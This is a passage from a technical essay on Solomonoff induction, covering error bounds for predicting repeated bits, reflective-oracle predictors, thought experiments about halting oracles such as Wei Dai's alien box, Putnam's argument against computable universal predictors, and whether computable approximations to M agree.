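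Lattimore and colleagues joined infinitely many such strings, with n increasing, and wrote every bit twice. At infinitely many of the repeats, M assigns a substantial share of its probability to programs that print nothing more, so its probability for the correct bit does not converge to 1. That probability stays above a fixed positive number while the probability of the wrong bit tends to zero, so M eventually gives the correct bit the higher probability at every repeat.

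Rescaling M to M_norm removes the probability M assigns to the sequence stopping. Lattimore and colleagues consider a computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. They prove that if the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the probability M_norm assigns to the predicted bits converges to 1.

The proof depends on being able to detect when a program's output breaks the rule. We can then cut the output off at the first wrong bit, which turns the program into a self-delimiting program for one finite string. For a history x, the programs that break the rule at the next bit therefore have a combined weight of at most about 2^(−K(x)). Along every infinite sequence, 2^(−K(x)) shrinks towards zero relative to M(x), so the wrong bit's share of the weight also tends to zero.

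Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved the last fact in 2010 but did not publish the proof. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version, but their own results imply the theorem. They also suspect that only certain versions of the original M fail.

Neth argues that normalising makes it harder to defend Solomonoff induction as an ideal that computable methods approximate. M can be approximated from below, and M_norm does lose this property. But the next-bit probabilities are only limit-computable under both M and M_norm, so normalising makes prediction no harder.

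### How fast the errors shrink

Convergence alone does not bound the total prediction error. On a computable sequence with a k-bit description, that total is at most about 0.69k. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for a computable rule in an uncomputable sequence.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that, for some choice of the odd bits, M_norm's errors on the repeated bits have an infinite sum. However, if we raise each error to any fixed power above 1, the sum is finite for every computable rule and every sequence that obeys it. For example, errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, but their squares sum to about 0.64.

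The guaranteed divergence is very slow. At infinitely many lengths N, the sum is at least a constant times log N / log log N, a ratio that is about 5 for a million bits and about 8 for a trillion. M_norm gives the wrong bit the higher probability only finitely often, because the sum of squares is finite and each such mistake adds at least 1/4 to it.

The upper bounds depend on the kind of rule. The table gives the bounds for squared errors, where k is the length of a program that decides whether a string obeys the rule. In the last row, k is the length of a program that computes the labels.

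| Rule | Sum of errors | Bound on the sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any computable pattern | Can be infinite | A constant times k⁴ · 2^(2k) |
| Labels from a classifier with a fixed computable time limit | Can be infinite | A constant times k³ · (log k)⁴ |

For k = 20, the first expression is about 2 × 10^17 and the second is about 3 million, excluding the unknown constants. The general bound is therefore too large to be useful for any realistic amount of data. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound also holds for general patterns. The infinite sum in the last row can occur even for a classifier that labels everything 0.

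### The game between Alice and Bob

Both results come from a game that Andreev and Kumok devised for a related problem, described in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes…* (2014). Two players, Alice and Bob, move on the tree of all finite strings. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of 1. Bob has one unit of flow at the empty string, and the total flow he sends from x to x0 and x1 cannot exceed the flow at x. Both players can increase their amounts but never decrease them.

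Alice's weight on x represents the probability of breaking the rule just after x, and Bob's flow at x represents the probability he gives to x itself. The error at x is the weight divided by the flow. Alice wins if the errors along some branch, each raised to the chosen power, sum to more than an agreed target.

If Bob knew Alice's final weights in advance, he could keep every sum at or below 1 by dividing his flow in proportion to them. Without that knowledge, he loses when the power and target are both 1. Alice starts by putting a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00.

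- If Bob sends less than 1/2 to the string 0, both errors exceed 1/2 and Alice has already won.
- If he sends more than 1/2, less than 1/2 is left for the string 1. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there, and the error exceeds 1.
- If he sends exactly 1/2, all of it must continue to 00 to keep the sum at 1. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on the string 01. Bob can never send more than 1/2 there, so the error at 01 is at least 1, and the error at 0 adds at least 1/4.

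Alice can exceed any target with power 1 by repeating this kind of threat inside ever larger trees. Her strategy produces a sequence that is bad for M when Bob plays the rising estimates of M. A program can then compute Alice's moves, so her weights belong to a semimeasure that M dominates, and M's weights on the rule-breaking bits are at least a fixed fraction of hers.

For powers above 1, Bob can keep the sum finite. For each i, he keeps the number of strings on any branch with errors above 2^(−i) below i(i + 1) · 2^i. With i = 3, for example, fewer than 96 strings on a branch can have errors above 1/8. Whenever a branch reaches the limit, he sends just enough extra flow along it to bring one of the errors down. The errors between 2^(−i) and twice that can then add up to 2i(i + 1), and the sum of this over all i is infinite. Their squares add up to at most 4i(i + 1)/2^i, and the sum of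 this over all i is 32.

Bob's strategy gives a bound for M because M dominates the semimeasure formed by his flow. The dominance factor can be as small as about 2^(−k) for a rule with a k-bit program, so the general bound is exponential. For classifiers, Bob can play against all candidate programs at once. He groups them by following the label that most remaining candidates give. A candidate in the minority moves to the next group, and each move at least halves the number of candidates that share its history, so k groups are enough for nearly 2^k programs. Bob can list the candidates because the time limit lets him cut off any program that runs too long.

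The infinite sum depends on Bob having to commit early. Andreev and Kumok prove that a closely related sum, of 2^(−K(x))/M(x) over the prefixes of a sequence, becomes finite if the predictor has the answers to all halting questions. Without those answers, their sum can be infinite even on the sequence of a computably enumerable set, where M's average loss tends to zero.

### Which sources could produce the bad sequences

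An infinite sum of errors can distort predictions about the whole future. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who watch the sun rise every day. The first sees only the sunrises and some random data. The second also receives daily output from a black box with no known connection to the sun. For some outputs, the second person's probability that the sun will rise tomorrow tends to 1, yet they remain certain that it will fail to rise on some later day.

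Laplace's rule also makes a sunrise tomorrow nearly certain while giving zero probability to an endless run of sunrises. M avoids this when the data record only sunrises, but it can happen again when the data also include an uncomputable stream of irrelevant information.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov call the black-box outputs that have this effect "fearful sequences" and note that they have measure zero under every computable measure. Even a program with unlimited random bits produces one with probability zero. This fits the bound of K(μ) · ln 2 for computable sources, because errors with a finite expected sum have an infinite sum with probability zero. A lack of order in the odd bits is therefore not enough to cause this effect.

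### A predictor that can copy its own forecasts

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) obtains a stronger guarantee by changing the class of hypotheses. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine print a 1 with probability greater than p?", where the machine uses random bits and may consult the same oracle.

The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability equals p. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing a 1 exceeds one half, then prints the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be false. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the machine prints a 1 half the time and the answers are consistent. If a machine might never print its next bit, the oracle also divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so every hypothesis is a proper probability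 measure.

The resulting predictor, ξ, dominates every hypothesis in its class and is itself in the class. A machine with the oracle can also calculate ξ's next-bit probabilities to any accuracy. The class therefore includes a comparison hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies ξ everywhere else. We could not assume that M's mixture contained such a hypothesis.

On the repeated-bit sequence, this hypothesis and ξ have identical losses at the odd positions, so those losses cancel. The hypothesis loses nothing on the repeats, and dominance gives

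total log-loss of ξ on the repeated bits ≤ K(rule) + a constant.

The errors themselves therefore add up to a finite total, at most 0.69 times the right-hand side. For a 100-bit rule, the bound is about 69 plus a constant, whatever the odd bits are.

A rule can also set the probability of a bit, or a range for that probability, without determining the bit itself. If a rule requires the chance of a 1 to lie between 0.6 and 0.8 at certain steps, Kusum bounds the expected sum of the squared distances between ξ's forecasts and that range. The bound is about 0.35 times the rule's description length plus a constant. It has the same form as the bound in Solomonoff's convergence theorem, but it doesn't require the rest of the data to have a computable source.

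This bears on two questions in Scott Garrabrant's *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*. One is whether M's probabilities converge to the true bias of a coin when that bias is uncomputable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that they do in an average sense, which still allows large errors at rare steps. The other concerns a sequence whose odd bits come from a fair coin and whose even bits come from an adversary who sees all earlier bits and can choose uncomputably. Garrabrant asked whether the predictions for the odd bits converge to one half. Kusum proves that ξ's do, with probability one, but leaves the question open for M. Lattimore and colleagues had listed the general problem of random patterns among their open questions.

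The guarantee relies on an oracle. No program can calculate ξ's forecasts without it, and no program can replace it exactly. The oracle can be limit-computable, as M's next-bit probabilities are, so in this respect ξ is no harder to compute than M. But a program can approximate M(x) by estimates that only rise, and no program can do this for ξ(x). If one could, ξ would be computable, because the true values for all strings of one length sum to exactly 1, so lower bounds on the other strings would give an upper bound on each string. Like any other predictor, ξ also has a diagonal sequence.

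### Scoring only the bits that matter

Someone who classifies images doesn't need to predict the images, only their labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss an "online" version of M that takes each input as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. If a k-bit program computes the labels, the errors of this version sum to at most k · ln 2 plus a constant on every sequence of inputs, computable or not. This avoids the infinite sum without using a reflective oracle. However, the user must specify in advance which bits to predict, so the method does not cover someone who wants consistent probabilities for every bit and may later ask about overlapping patterns.

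The same distinction applies to computable predictors. Leshem constructs one whose average loss on any sequence is eventually no worse than that of any primitive-recursive forecaster, a large class. This class includes the forecaster that assigns probability one half at odd positions and copies the earlier bit at even positions. But the guarantee covers only the loss on all bits together. The predictor itself lies outside the class, so a forecaster that matches its predictions at odd positions may lie outside it too. If only the repeated bits matter, the user should score the competing forecasters on those bits alone.

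The diagonal sequence is a more practical concern for a predictor that runs on a computer than for M. An adversary needs only a copy of that predictor and enough computing time to construct the sequence, whereas constructing it against M requires probabilities that no program can calculate.

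## Thought experiments about halting oracles

An adversary can make M predict badly, but only by producing very unusual data. The best-known philosophical objection to the zero weight relies instead on a hypothetical device that people would have good reason to trust.

### Wei Dai's box

Wei Dai's *is induction unformalizable?* (2005) tells a story about a halting oracle, a device that correctly says whether any given program will halt. Aliens tell humanity that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell it halting oracles. They provide a free sample, and scientists find no fault in it, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. The AI uses a version of Solomonoff's prior, so it assigns halting oracles zero probability and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance. Dai concluded that the prior doesn't fully capture what people mean by induction,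 because people would be open to evidence of uncomputable phenomena.

The idea is older than Dai's story. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) quotes the logician Martin Davis, who asked in 1958 how anyone could rule out extraterrestrial visitors bringing such a device. In *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004), Harvey Friedman imagined an alien crystal ball that answers halting questions about programs of at most 100 instructions.

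Friedman's limit leaves only finitely many programs to answer for, so an ordinary program with a stored table could give the same answers. M gives that program positive weight, and gives zero weight only to a box that is right about programs of every size. Dmytro Taranovsky notes in *On Hypercomputation* that a size-limited device is compatible with computable physics and might have almost all the practical benefits of a true oracle.

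In Dai's story, the AI makes a bad prediction, cannot believe a true claim, and turns down a good purchase. These failures can occur separately.

### Predicting the answers

M would predict the box's correct answers much better than if it treated them as lucky guesses. If the scientists submit programs in a fixed order, so that the answers form the halting sequence, M's total loss on the first n answers is only about log₂ n bits, plus smaller terms. In *Re*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Toby Ord asked whether a sceptic would still reject an oracle's answers after 1,000 years of use without a detected error. At one question per hour, that is about 8.8 million answers. M would lose at most about 35 bits plus a constant on them, whereas a predictor that gave each answer a probability of 1/2 would lose 8.8 million bits.

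M assigns zero probability to the box being right forever. If the programs run on an effectively optimal machine, M's loss grows by about one bit, on average, each time the number of answers doubles. After a million correct answers, M therefore assigns a probability of roughly one half to the next million all being correct, while someone who trusted the aliens would be far more confident.

However, being confident that the next answer will be correct doesn't help them predict whether it will be "halts" or "runs forever". To predict that, they have to work out what the program does, and no computable method can do this for every program.

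Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied to Dai in the email discussion *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) that using M doesn't require assuming the universe is computable. M is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution that someone might use to reason about the universe. If human reasoning is computable, M's mixture includes it, even when people are reasoning about uncomputable things, so by the regret bound people can outperform M by at most a constant. Dai agreed that a computable person who came to believe in uncomputable physics would seem to gain no advantage in a prediction game.

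Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable if its predictions converge to the truth, and optimal if it does as well as any available rival. Dai's story shows a limit to M's reliability, while Yudkowsky defends M's optimality in his reply.

### The fine-structure constant

A 2012 forum discussion included a version of the problem without aliens. In it, the first few thousand binary digits of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, match an uncomputable sequence with a simple definition, such as the halting sequence. The natural conclusion is that the match will continue forever, but M gives this zero probability.

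One participant called the problem a red herring, because M assigns probabilities to observations, not to explanations, and knowing the explanation would not help anyone predict better than M. A critic replied that people can often compute the first several terms of an uncomputable sequence. This is true, since we can run some programs until they halt and prove that others never will. But programs can do both too, and M's mixture includes those programs. Someone who guesses the explanation early might save 200 bits while M is still shifting weight to such a program, but this saving would not recur as the sequence continues.

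Believing the true explanation gives a computable person no lasting advantage over M, whether the digits are the halting sequence of an effectively optimal machine or the digits of Ω. In the first case, M eventually predicts the digits better than any computable believer. In the second, no computable believer beats M by more than a constant.

The critic also objected that M is itself uncomputable, so the comparison should not exclude other uncomputable priors. One that gave the constant's actual digits probability 1 would beat M. The reply was that M is optimal among priors that a program can approximate from below. That is correct, but it does not settle whether M should be compared only with those priors.

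A fair comparison also has to give both predictors the same data. The forum discussion *does solomonoff always win* describes someone who uses a halting oracle to calculate Ω while M gives each digit a probability of about one half. One question per digit is enough, because the person can ask whether the total probability of the programs that halt ever exceeds a given fraction. At one question per hour, they would have 1,000 digits after about 42 days, by which time M would have lost about 1,000 bits. But M never receives the oracle's answers. If the data include each answer just before the digit it determines, M only has to learn how the answers correspond to the digits.

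### A sheet of digits and a pair of devices

Suppose the aliens instead give us a sheet of 1,000 binary digits and say they are the first digits of Ω. We can verify the first few, later generations verify a few more, and every check agrees with the sheet. It seems that M must still give the next digit a probability of one half, because Ω is algorithmically random, while people would reasonably come to trust the sheet.

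This objection leaves the sheet out of M's data. If the data consist of the sheet followed by the checks, then "each check agrees with the sheet" is a short computable rule, and M can learn it:

1. Consider a source that tosses a fair coin for each digit on the sheet and then copies those digits as the results of the checks. This source is computable, so M's total loss on the sheet and the checks is at most 1,000 bits, plus the length of the rule, plus a constant.
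2. The digits of Ω are incompressible, so M loses at least 1,000 bits minus a constant on the sheet alone.
3. M's total loss on the checks is therefore at most the length of the rule plus a constant, however many digits people verify.

The constant could still exceed the number of checks anyone can make. Suppose M initially gives the copying rule 2^(−30) times as much weight as the hypothesis that the checks are coin tosses. Each agreement doubles the ratio, so the two hypotheses have equal weight after 30 agreements. After 40, M's probability that the next check will agree is above 99.9%. Someone who starts with odds of about 1 in 1,000 that the aliens are honest reaches even odds after ten agreements. If humanity only ever manages 25 checks, this person will end up trusting the sheet, while M's probability of another agreement will be only about 52%.

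Uncomputability doesn't cause this delay. With the same starting weights, M would need just as many agreements before it gave a high probability to the next entry on a sheet of recorded coin tosses. M's predictions also cover digits that nobody checks. After enough agreements, M gives a high probability to the 900th check agreeing with the sheet, if someone ever makes it. But M can't represent the further claim that the digits come from an endless sequence that is exactly Ω.

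Suppose that two devices take turns to print the digits of Ω, with the second always printing the same digit as the first. This is the repeated-bit sequence of Lattimore and colleagues with Ω in the odd positions, so the rescaled M learns to predict that the second device will match the first. Similarly, if a lamp lights up whenever the box has answered "halts", M can learn to predict the lamp, because programs in the mixture can use the box's printed answers even though they cannot contain an oracle.

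### Believing that the box is an oracle

Even if M predicts the box well, it gives zero probability to a claim that might be true. Defenders reply that any finite record fits some computable hypothesis. For example, the box might be right about every program up to some enormous size and wrong about larger ones.

Testing can't rule this out. Leitsch and colleagues point out that one wrong answer would expose a false oracle, but no finite number of correct answers would prove an oracle genuine. The box couldn't prove all its answers either, because no proof system that a program can check has a proof for every program that runs forever. In *Re*, a reply to Dai, Hal Finney (2005) suggested a less exotic explanation for the box's success. If P = NP, which is still an open question, an efficient program might solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such a program could pass many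 of the tests people would think to set.

People can still design a test for a particular impostor. Suppose they suspect that the box answers "halts" only when some formal system has a proof of halting shorter than N symbols, where N is enormous but easy to describe. They can write a program that searches every proof shorter than N symbols, runs forever if it finds a proof that it will itself halt, and halts otherwise. If the formal system proves only true statements, the program halts, but the system has no proof of this shorter than N symbols. The impostor would therefore answer "runs forever", while a true oracle would answer "halts". An impostor with a larger N or a stronger formal system could still pass the test. The reasoning behind the test is computable, so M's mixture also includes programs that use it.

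Timothy Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, worried that the argument from finite data also seems to show that we can never know that a calculator really multiplies, since nobody can check more than finitely many of its answers. For a calculator, M gives more weight to the hypothesis without a cutoff, because multiplication has a short program and adding a cutoff makes it longer. For the box, no such program exists, so every program in the mixture must eventually make a mistake, stop, or give less than certain predictions. M therefore treats two devices with equally good records differently. The argument from finite data explains why observations can't remove this difference, but it doesn't justify it.

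It is less clear that people could do better. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, studied programs that read an endless stream of data and keep outputting verdicts on a theory. They proved that if each observation is a yes or a no, no program settles permanently on "true" exactly when the data are the halting sequence. If one did, another program could search the tree of possible answers, discard the branches on which the verdict later changes, and so compute the halting sequence. So if a person reasons computably and a true oracle would eventually convince them for good, some false oracle would too.

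Kelly and Schulte found that testing becomes easier if a single observation can be any whole number. Suppose the box also reports exactly how many steps each halting program takes. We could then expose any false box by running programs, because we would eventually see either a program still running after its reported number of steps or one stopping when the box had reported that it runs forever. But in practice the box would have to print the number one digit at a time, and a false box could go on printing digits forever.

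These results also make it harder to claim that people simply have a better prior than M. A Bayesian who gives positive probability to "this box is a halting oracle" must reduce it to zero as soon as the box gives a wrong answer, and no computable person can always recognise a wrong answer immediately. The people in Dai's story may be right to trust the box, but they can't be doing exact Bayesian updating on the oracle hypothesis.

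### Why a stronger prior has the same problem

One possible remedy is to base the prior on machines with a halting oracle, which would give the aliens' box positive weight. But as Dai pointed out, the new prior would give zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for these stronger machines. He had earlier proposed weighting objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory, whether or not a program could compute them. That prior also gives zero probability to some devices, such as one that can decide every statement of set theory.

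Dai later gave a general argument based on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number not definable in fewer than a given number of words". Under any well-defined prior, some objects have a probability below a tiny threshold that is easy to name. The first of these objects in alphabetical order has a short description in exactly those terms, so a truly universal prior should have given it a higher probability. No definable prior can therefore give every object with a short description the weight it seems to warrant. So M's exclusion of uncomputable hypotheses is not by itself a reason to choose another prior, although it might still matter which hypotheses a prior excludes.

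### An event without a deadline

The missing hypothesis can affect the probability of something observable. Dai's example is a sequence built from the Busy Beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. These numbers grow faster than any computable function. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, with the number of states doubling each time. For machines with two tape symbols, the first three runs have 1, 6 and 107 ones. The fourth has BB(8), which is far too large to write out.

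Anyone who knows the definition is certain that every run of ones will end. But as a run continues, M's probability that another zero will ever appear gets closer to 0, because "ones forever from here" is a computable hypothesis and its share of the weight keeps growing. M can therefore assign a probability near 1 to the false claim that the run will never end, so lacking the correct hypothesis can harm some of its predictions.

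Yet being certain that a zero will come would make a computable person's predictions of the next bit worse. The probabilities they give to a zero at each step would have to add up to infinity over an endless run of ones, so their total loss would grow without limit as the ones continued. The later runs are so long that this loss would eventually exceed any computable function of the number of runs so far.

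M avoids most of this loss because its mixture includes programs that find the end of a run by simulating the right machine. The instructions for an eight-state machine fit into about 83 bits, so M's total loss up to the end of the fourth run is at most about 83 bits plus a constant. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore correct about next-bit predictions, but M's probabilities for open-ended events can still be inaccurate.

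### Deciding what to pay

The AI's refusal to allow the sale does not follow from the zero weight. Finney remarked that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money, even if it was not a true oracle. Someone who asked one question per hour for 80 years would get about 700,000 answers. M gives positive probability to all of them being right, and after a long enough trial, the expected number of right answers under M would be close to the total. M can also learn to predict the benefits of acting on the answers, since those benefits are observations too. The zero weight would reduce the price only if the buyer cared about the box being right forever.

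Good predictions do not guarantee good decisions in every game, however. *does solomonoff always win* compares three games in which a person competes with M at predicting bits:

- If the players state probabilities and the score is log-loss, the regret bound limits the person's lead.
- If they bet part of a limited fortune at even odds, the person can end up with at most a constant multiple of M's fortune.
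- If they must call each bit and win or lose a dollar, the adversary who always picks M's less likely bit makes M lose every round, while someone who always makes the same call may break even.

In the dollar game, the smallest error in a probability can cost as much as a large one. Yudkowsky thought this result depended on an adversary more intelligent than the predictor and asked for a more natural example. *does solomonoff always win* objects that calling such adversaries rare requires a prior over all environments, including uncomputable ones, and that nobody has one. It also includes a suggestion to choose at random among computable strategies, with more weight on those that have done well, which limits the damage if the payoffs are bounded.

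Asked for a natural example, Dai proposed a bet on the Busy Beaver sequence. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100). Someone who knows the definition should almost always bet on 1, because the later runs are so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than 1. An agent that predicts with M will bet on 0 whenever M's probability of a zero exceeds 2^(−100). This happens repeatedly, at positions with short descriptions, so the agent's shortfall grows without limit.

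But this shortfall is a tiny part of the total. Ignoring constants, fewer than 2^100 positions in a run have short enough descriptions, so the agent gives up at most about 1 per run. Always betting on 1 earns BB(8)/2^100 in the fourth run alone, an astronomically large amount. Dai anticipated the objection that M's mistakes become too rare, and proposed runs that grow more slowly, each as long as the smallest number without a short description given the earlier lengths. This would make the mistakes frequent, but only by placing the zeros where M gives them a low probability, as an adversary would.

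A stronger argument from Dai is that people can make decisions using probabilities they cannot calculate. Suppose someone gives an event the probability 1/BB(100), and a bet on it pays BB(101). They can see that the bet has a high expected value without knowing either number. Choosing between two options only requires knowing which has the higher expected value, and people can sometimes prove this even when neither value is computable. The regret bound compares M with rivals whose probabilities are computable, so Yudkowsky's reply doesn't cover a person who decides this way. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, noted that such a person has only an incomplete description of their own probabilities, and that it was unclear how this would lead to action in general.

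The guessing games also leave out the fact that Dai's AI, in deciding whether to buy a box, would decide what data it sees. *does solomonoff always win* asks whether an agent using Solomonoff's prior could exploit an oracle as well as a person could, and notes that players who only guess never interact with the world. If the AI never tries a box, it gets no answers to learn from, and the regret bound applies only to the data it observes. A free sample would largely solve this problem, since M could learn from the sample's answers before the AI had to decide whether to buy.

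## Replacing the predictor with one that can be run

The AI in Dai's story could not use Solomonoff's prior, because no computer can calculate the prior's predictions. Defenders often reply that computable approximations are good enough, but this reply combines two claims. The first is that computable models approximate the data, which explains why M does well on many uncomputable sequences. The second is that some computable predictor can replace M, and anyone who wants an actual forecast needs this to be true.

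### Estimates that come without an error bound

When a program approximates M, its estimate of M(x) can only rise, but its estimate of a forecast such as M(x1)/M(x) can rise or fall. Suppose the data so far are 01 on the toy machine with five programs, and we want the probability that the next bit is 0. If only the copying program has printed anything, the estimate is 1/2. When the alternating program prints its output, the estimate rises to 9/10. If the program that prints 01 and then nothing more takes a million steps to print it, the estimate stays at 9/10 until then and drops to 9/14, or about 0.64. On a universal machine some programs are always still running, and we can't tell how much they will change the estimate.

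Leike and Hutter proved that M's next-bit probabilities are limit-computable but that no program can approximate them from below. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose a program could do it, and use it as follows:

1. Approximate the probability of a 1 after one 1, after two 1s, after three, and so on, until some estimate passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of ones is computable and M learns to predict it.
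2. Write down that run of ones, followed by a 0.
3. Search for a further run of ones after which the probability of another 1 again exceeds 1/2. Write it down, add a 0, and repeat this step forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the bound on M's errors, which allows only finitely many such mistakes on a computable sequence, so the assumed program can't exist.

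To make a forecast, a user has to stop calculating at some point. Sterkenburg points out that a rule for when to stop is usable only if a program can follow it, and that the estimates and such a rule together form a computable predictor, which lacks M's guarantees. Allowing more computing time as more data arrive doesn't help, because the schedule is part of the program.

### Putnam's argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that Carnap's programme for inductive logic could not succeed. Putnam thought that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should also be computable, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method. He proved that no method meets both conditions. The adversary's construction against M gives a simpler proof than his original. Given any computable predictor Q, the adversary makes each bit of the sequence the one to which Q assigns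 the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. Q never assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step. Another computable predictor, which generates the sequence itself, predicts it perfectly.

Laplace's rule, for example, starts with equal probabilities, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. After 01 the probabilities are equal again, so the third bit is 0. The sequence continues as 010101…, a pattern anyone would recognise after a few bits, but Laplace's rule never learns it because it uses only the number of ones, not their order. We could mix in a program for alternating bits, but the improved predictor would fail on a different sequence.

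A program can't always tell whether a calculated probability is exactly 1/2. Leshem therefore estimates Q's probability for the next bit to within 1/6 and chooses the bit that the estimate makes less likely. Q then gives the correct bit a probability below 2/3, so random guesses made with Q's probabilities will be wrong at least a third of the time on average. Finer estimates bring this minimum as close to one half as we like.

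The adversary's sequence against Q is computable, unlike the one against M, so M gives it positive weight. How much better M does on this sequence depends on the length of Q's program. Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the sequence needs a program only slightly longer than Q's. If Q's program is 10,000 bits long, then over the first million bits of the sequence M loses at most about 10,000 bits plus a constant, while Q loses about a million.

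A predictor that can be run gives zero weight to every sequence that M does, and to at least one more. Any sequence with positive weight under a probability measure is computable from that measure, so a computable predictor gives zero weight to every uncomputable sequence. Putnam's argument shows that it also gives zero weight to at least one computable sequence.

Legg also shows that a powerful computable predictor can't be simple. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself have a program of about n bits or more, because every computable predictor fails to learn some sequence whose program is about as long as its own. Predictors of about this size do exist. One stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs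 of up to n bits until that many have printed enough output, and then it follows one that agrees with the data. For n = 1,000, this predictor's program takes about 1,020 bits plus a constant. But no general method can calculate the number it has to store. Legg also shows that, beyond moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

### Choosing the rivals

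M's regret bound holds against every predictor that a program can approximate from below. Whether those are the right predictors to compare M with depends on what the bound is meant to justify.

Sterkenburg starts from the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, does not face the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Uncomputable data may therefore occur, but any forecasting method people can develop is computable. This suggests judging a predictor by whether it does nearly as well as every computable predictor on every sequence. By that standard, M's heavy loss on Ω is not a fault, because every computable predictor loses just as much.

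A weighted mixture of all computable measures meets the standard. Solomonoff described such a mixture in 1964 and noted that it was uncomputable. Putnam's argument shows that any predictor that nearly matches all computable predictors must be uncomputable, so it isn't one of the methods people can develop.

Sterkenburg argues that Levin's larger class avoids the problem only for the probabilities of whole strings. M belongs to the class of semimeasures that it dominates, but M's next-bit predictions can't be approximated from below, so M does not belong to the corresponding class of predictors. Extending the class to all limit-computable predictors also fails, because one can repeat Putnam's construction with a halting oracle. Kusum's predictor belongs to the class it dominates, but it relies on a reflective oracle that no program can replace.

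If we drop the demand for computability and value M only for learning every computable source, it is hard to see why M should be the ideal. The mixture of all computable measures also learns every computable source, and it never loses probability when a program stops printing. Sterkenburg also asks why someone who accepts the rescaled M, which is only limit-computable, wouldn't prefer a mixture of all limit-computable measures.

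One limit-computable measure puts all its probability on the halting sequence, and another puts all of it on Ω, so the larger mixture would give both sequences positive weight, where M gives them zero. Its total loss on Ω would stay below a fixed number of bits, whereas M loses about a million bits on the first million digits. Nobody can run this mixture, but that is no reason to prefer M, which nobody can run either. M is easier to approximate, but only in the probabilities it gives to whole strings, not in its forecasts.

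### Approximations that never agree

One objection to M is that it depends on the choice of universal machine. The standard reply is that any two versions of M dominate each other, so their predictions converge with probability one as data accumulate. Another objection is that M is uncomputable, and the usual reply is that we can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that nobody can rely on both replies at once, because the predictions of different computable approximations need not converge with each other.

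The convergence theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, requires that any event with positive probability under one predictor also has positive probability under the other. All versions of M meet this condition, but two computable predictors may fail it, because each gives probability zero to its own bad sequence, to which the other may give positive probability.

One predictor always gives the next bit a 50% probability of being zero, while another divides its prior equally between a fair coin and an endless run of zeros. After 20 zeros, the mixed predictor gives the next zero a probability of more than 99.9999%, while the other still gives it 50%. If the zeros continue, the two will never agree, and the mixed predictor gave that outcome a prior probability of one half. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If the condition fails, one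 predictor must give positive probability to the two ending up in almost total disagreement about some event, which in this example is that the zeros continue forever.

Accepting only approximations that give probability zero to the same events as one another would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. Each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, so all the others would have to give that sequence probability zero too.

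Neth also considers the reply that an agent's real prior is M and that the approximation is just a tool for calculating M's probabilities. He answers that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make M the agent's real prior.

The argument shows only that convergence is not guaranteed. The predictions of two approximations still converge with probability one on data from any source that both include among their hypotheses. So their predictions may converge on coin flips and weather records but differ forever on a sequence that only one of them covers.

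### M as a gold standard

Solomonoff accepted that his method was uncomputable, but wrote in 1997 that it could still "serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Kosoy (2026) uses the same phrase in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, citing a 2024 book by Hutter and colleagues. On this view, M is an ideal like perfect rationality, and we can use it to judge what counts as an improvement even though nobody can reach it. The usual way to approximate M is to limit the programs' running time and raise the limit as computers improve.

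Sterkenburg doubts that getting closer to M describes progress in machine learning or is useful advice about it. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within the chosen limits, so every existing method counts as an approximation to some version of M. The advice doesn't specify which version to aim for or which approximation will work better in the near future. M's appeal is that it learns every computable source, but no computable approximation does. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to study the assumptions built into their methods.

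The objection that every predictor counts as an approximation to M works only if we choose the machine after seeing the predictor. If we fix the machine first, the distance between a predictor and M is well defined, and we can ask what a small distance guarantees.

### A small average error can hide a large one

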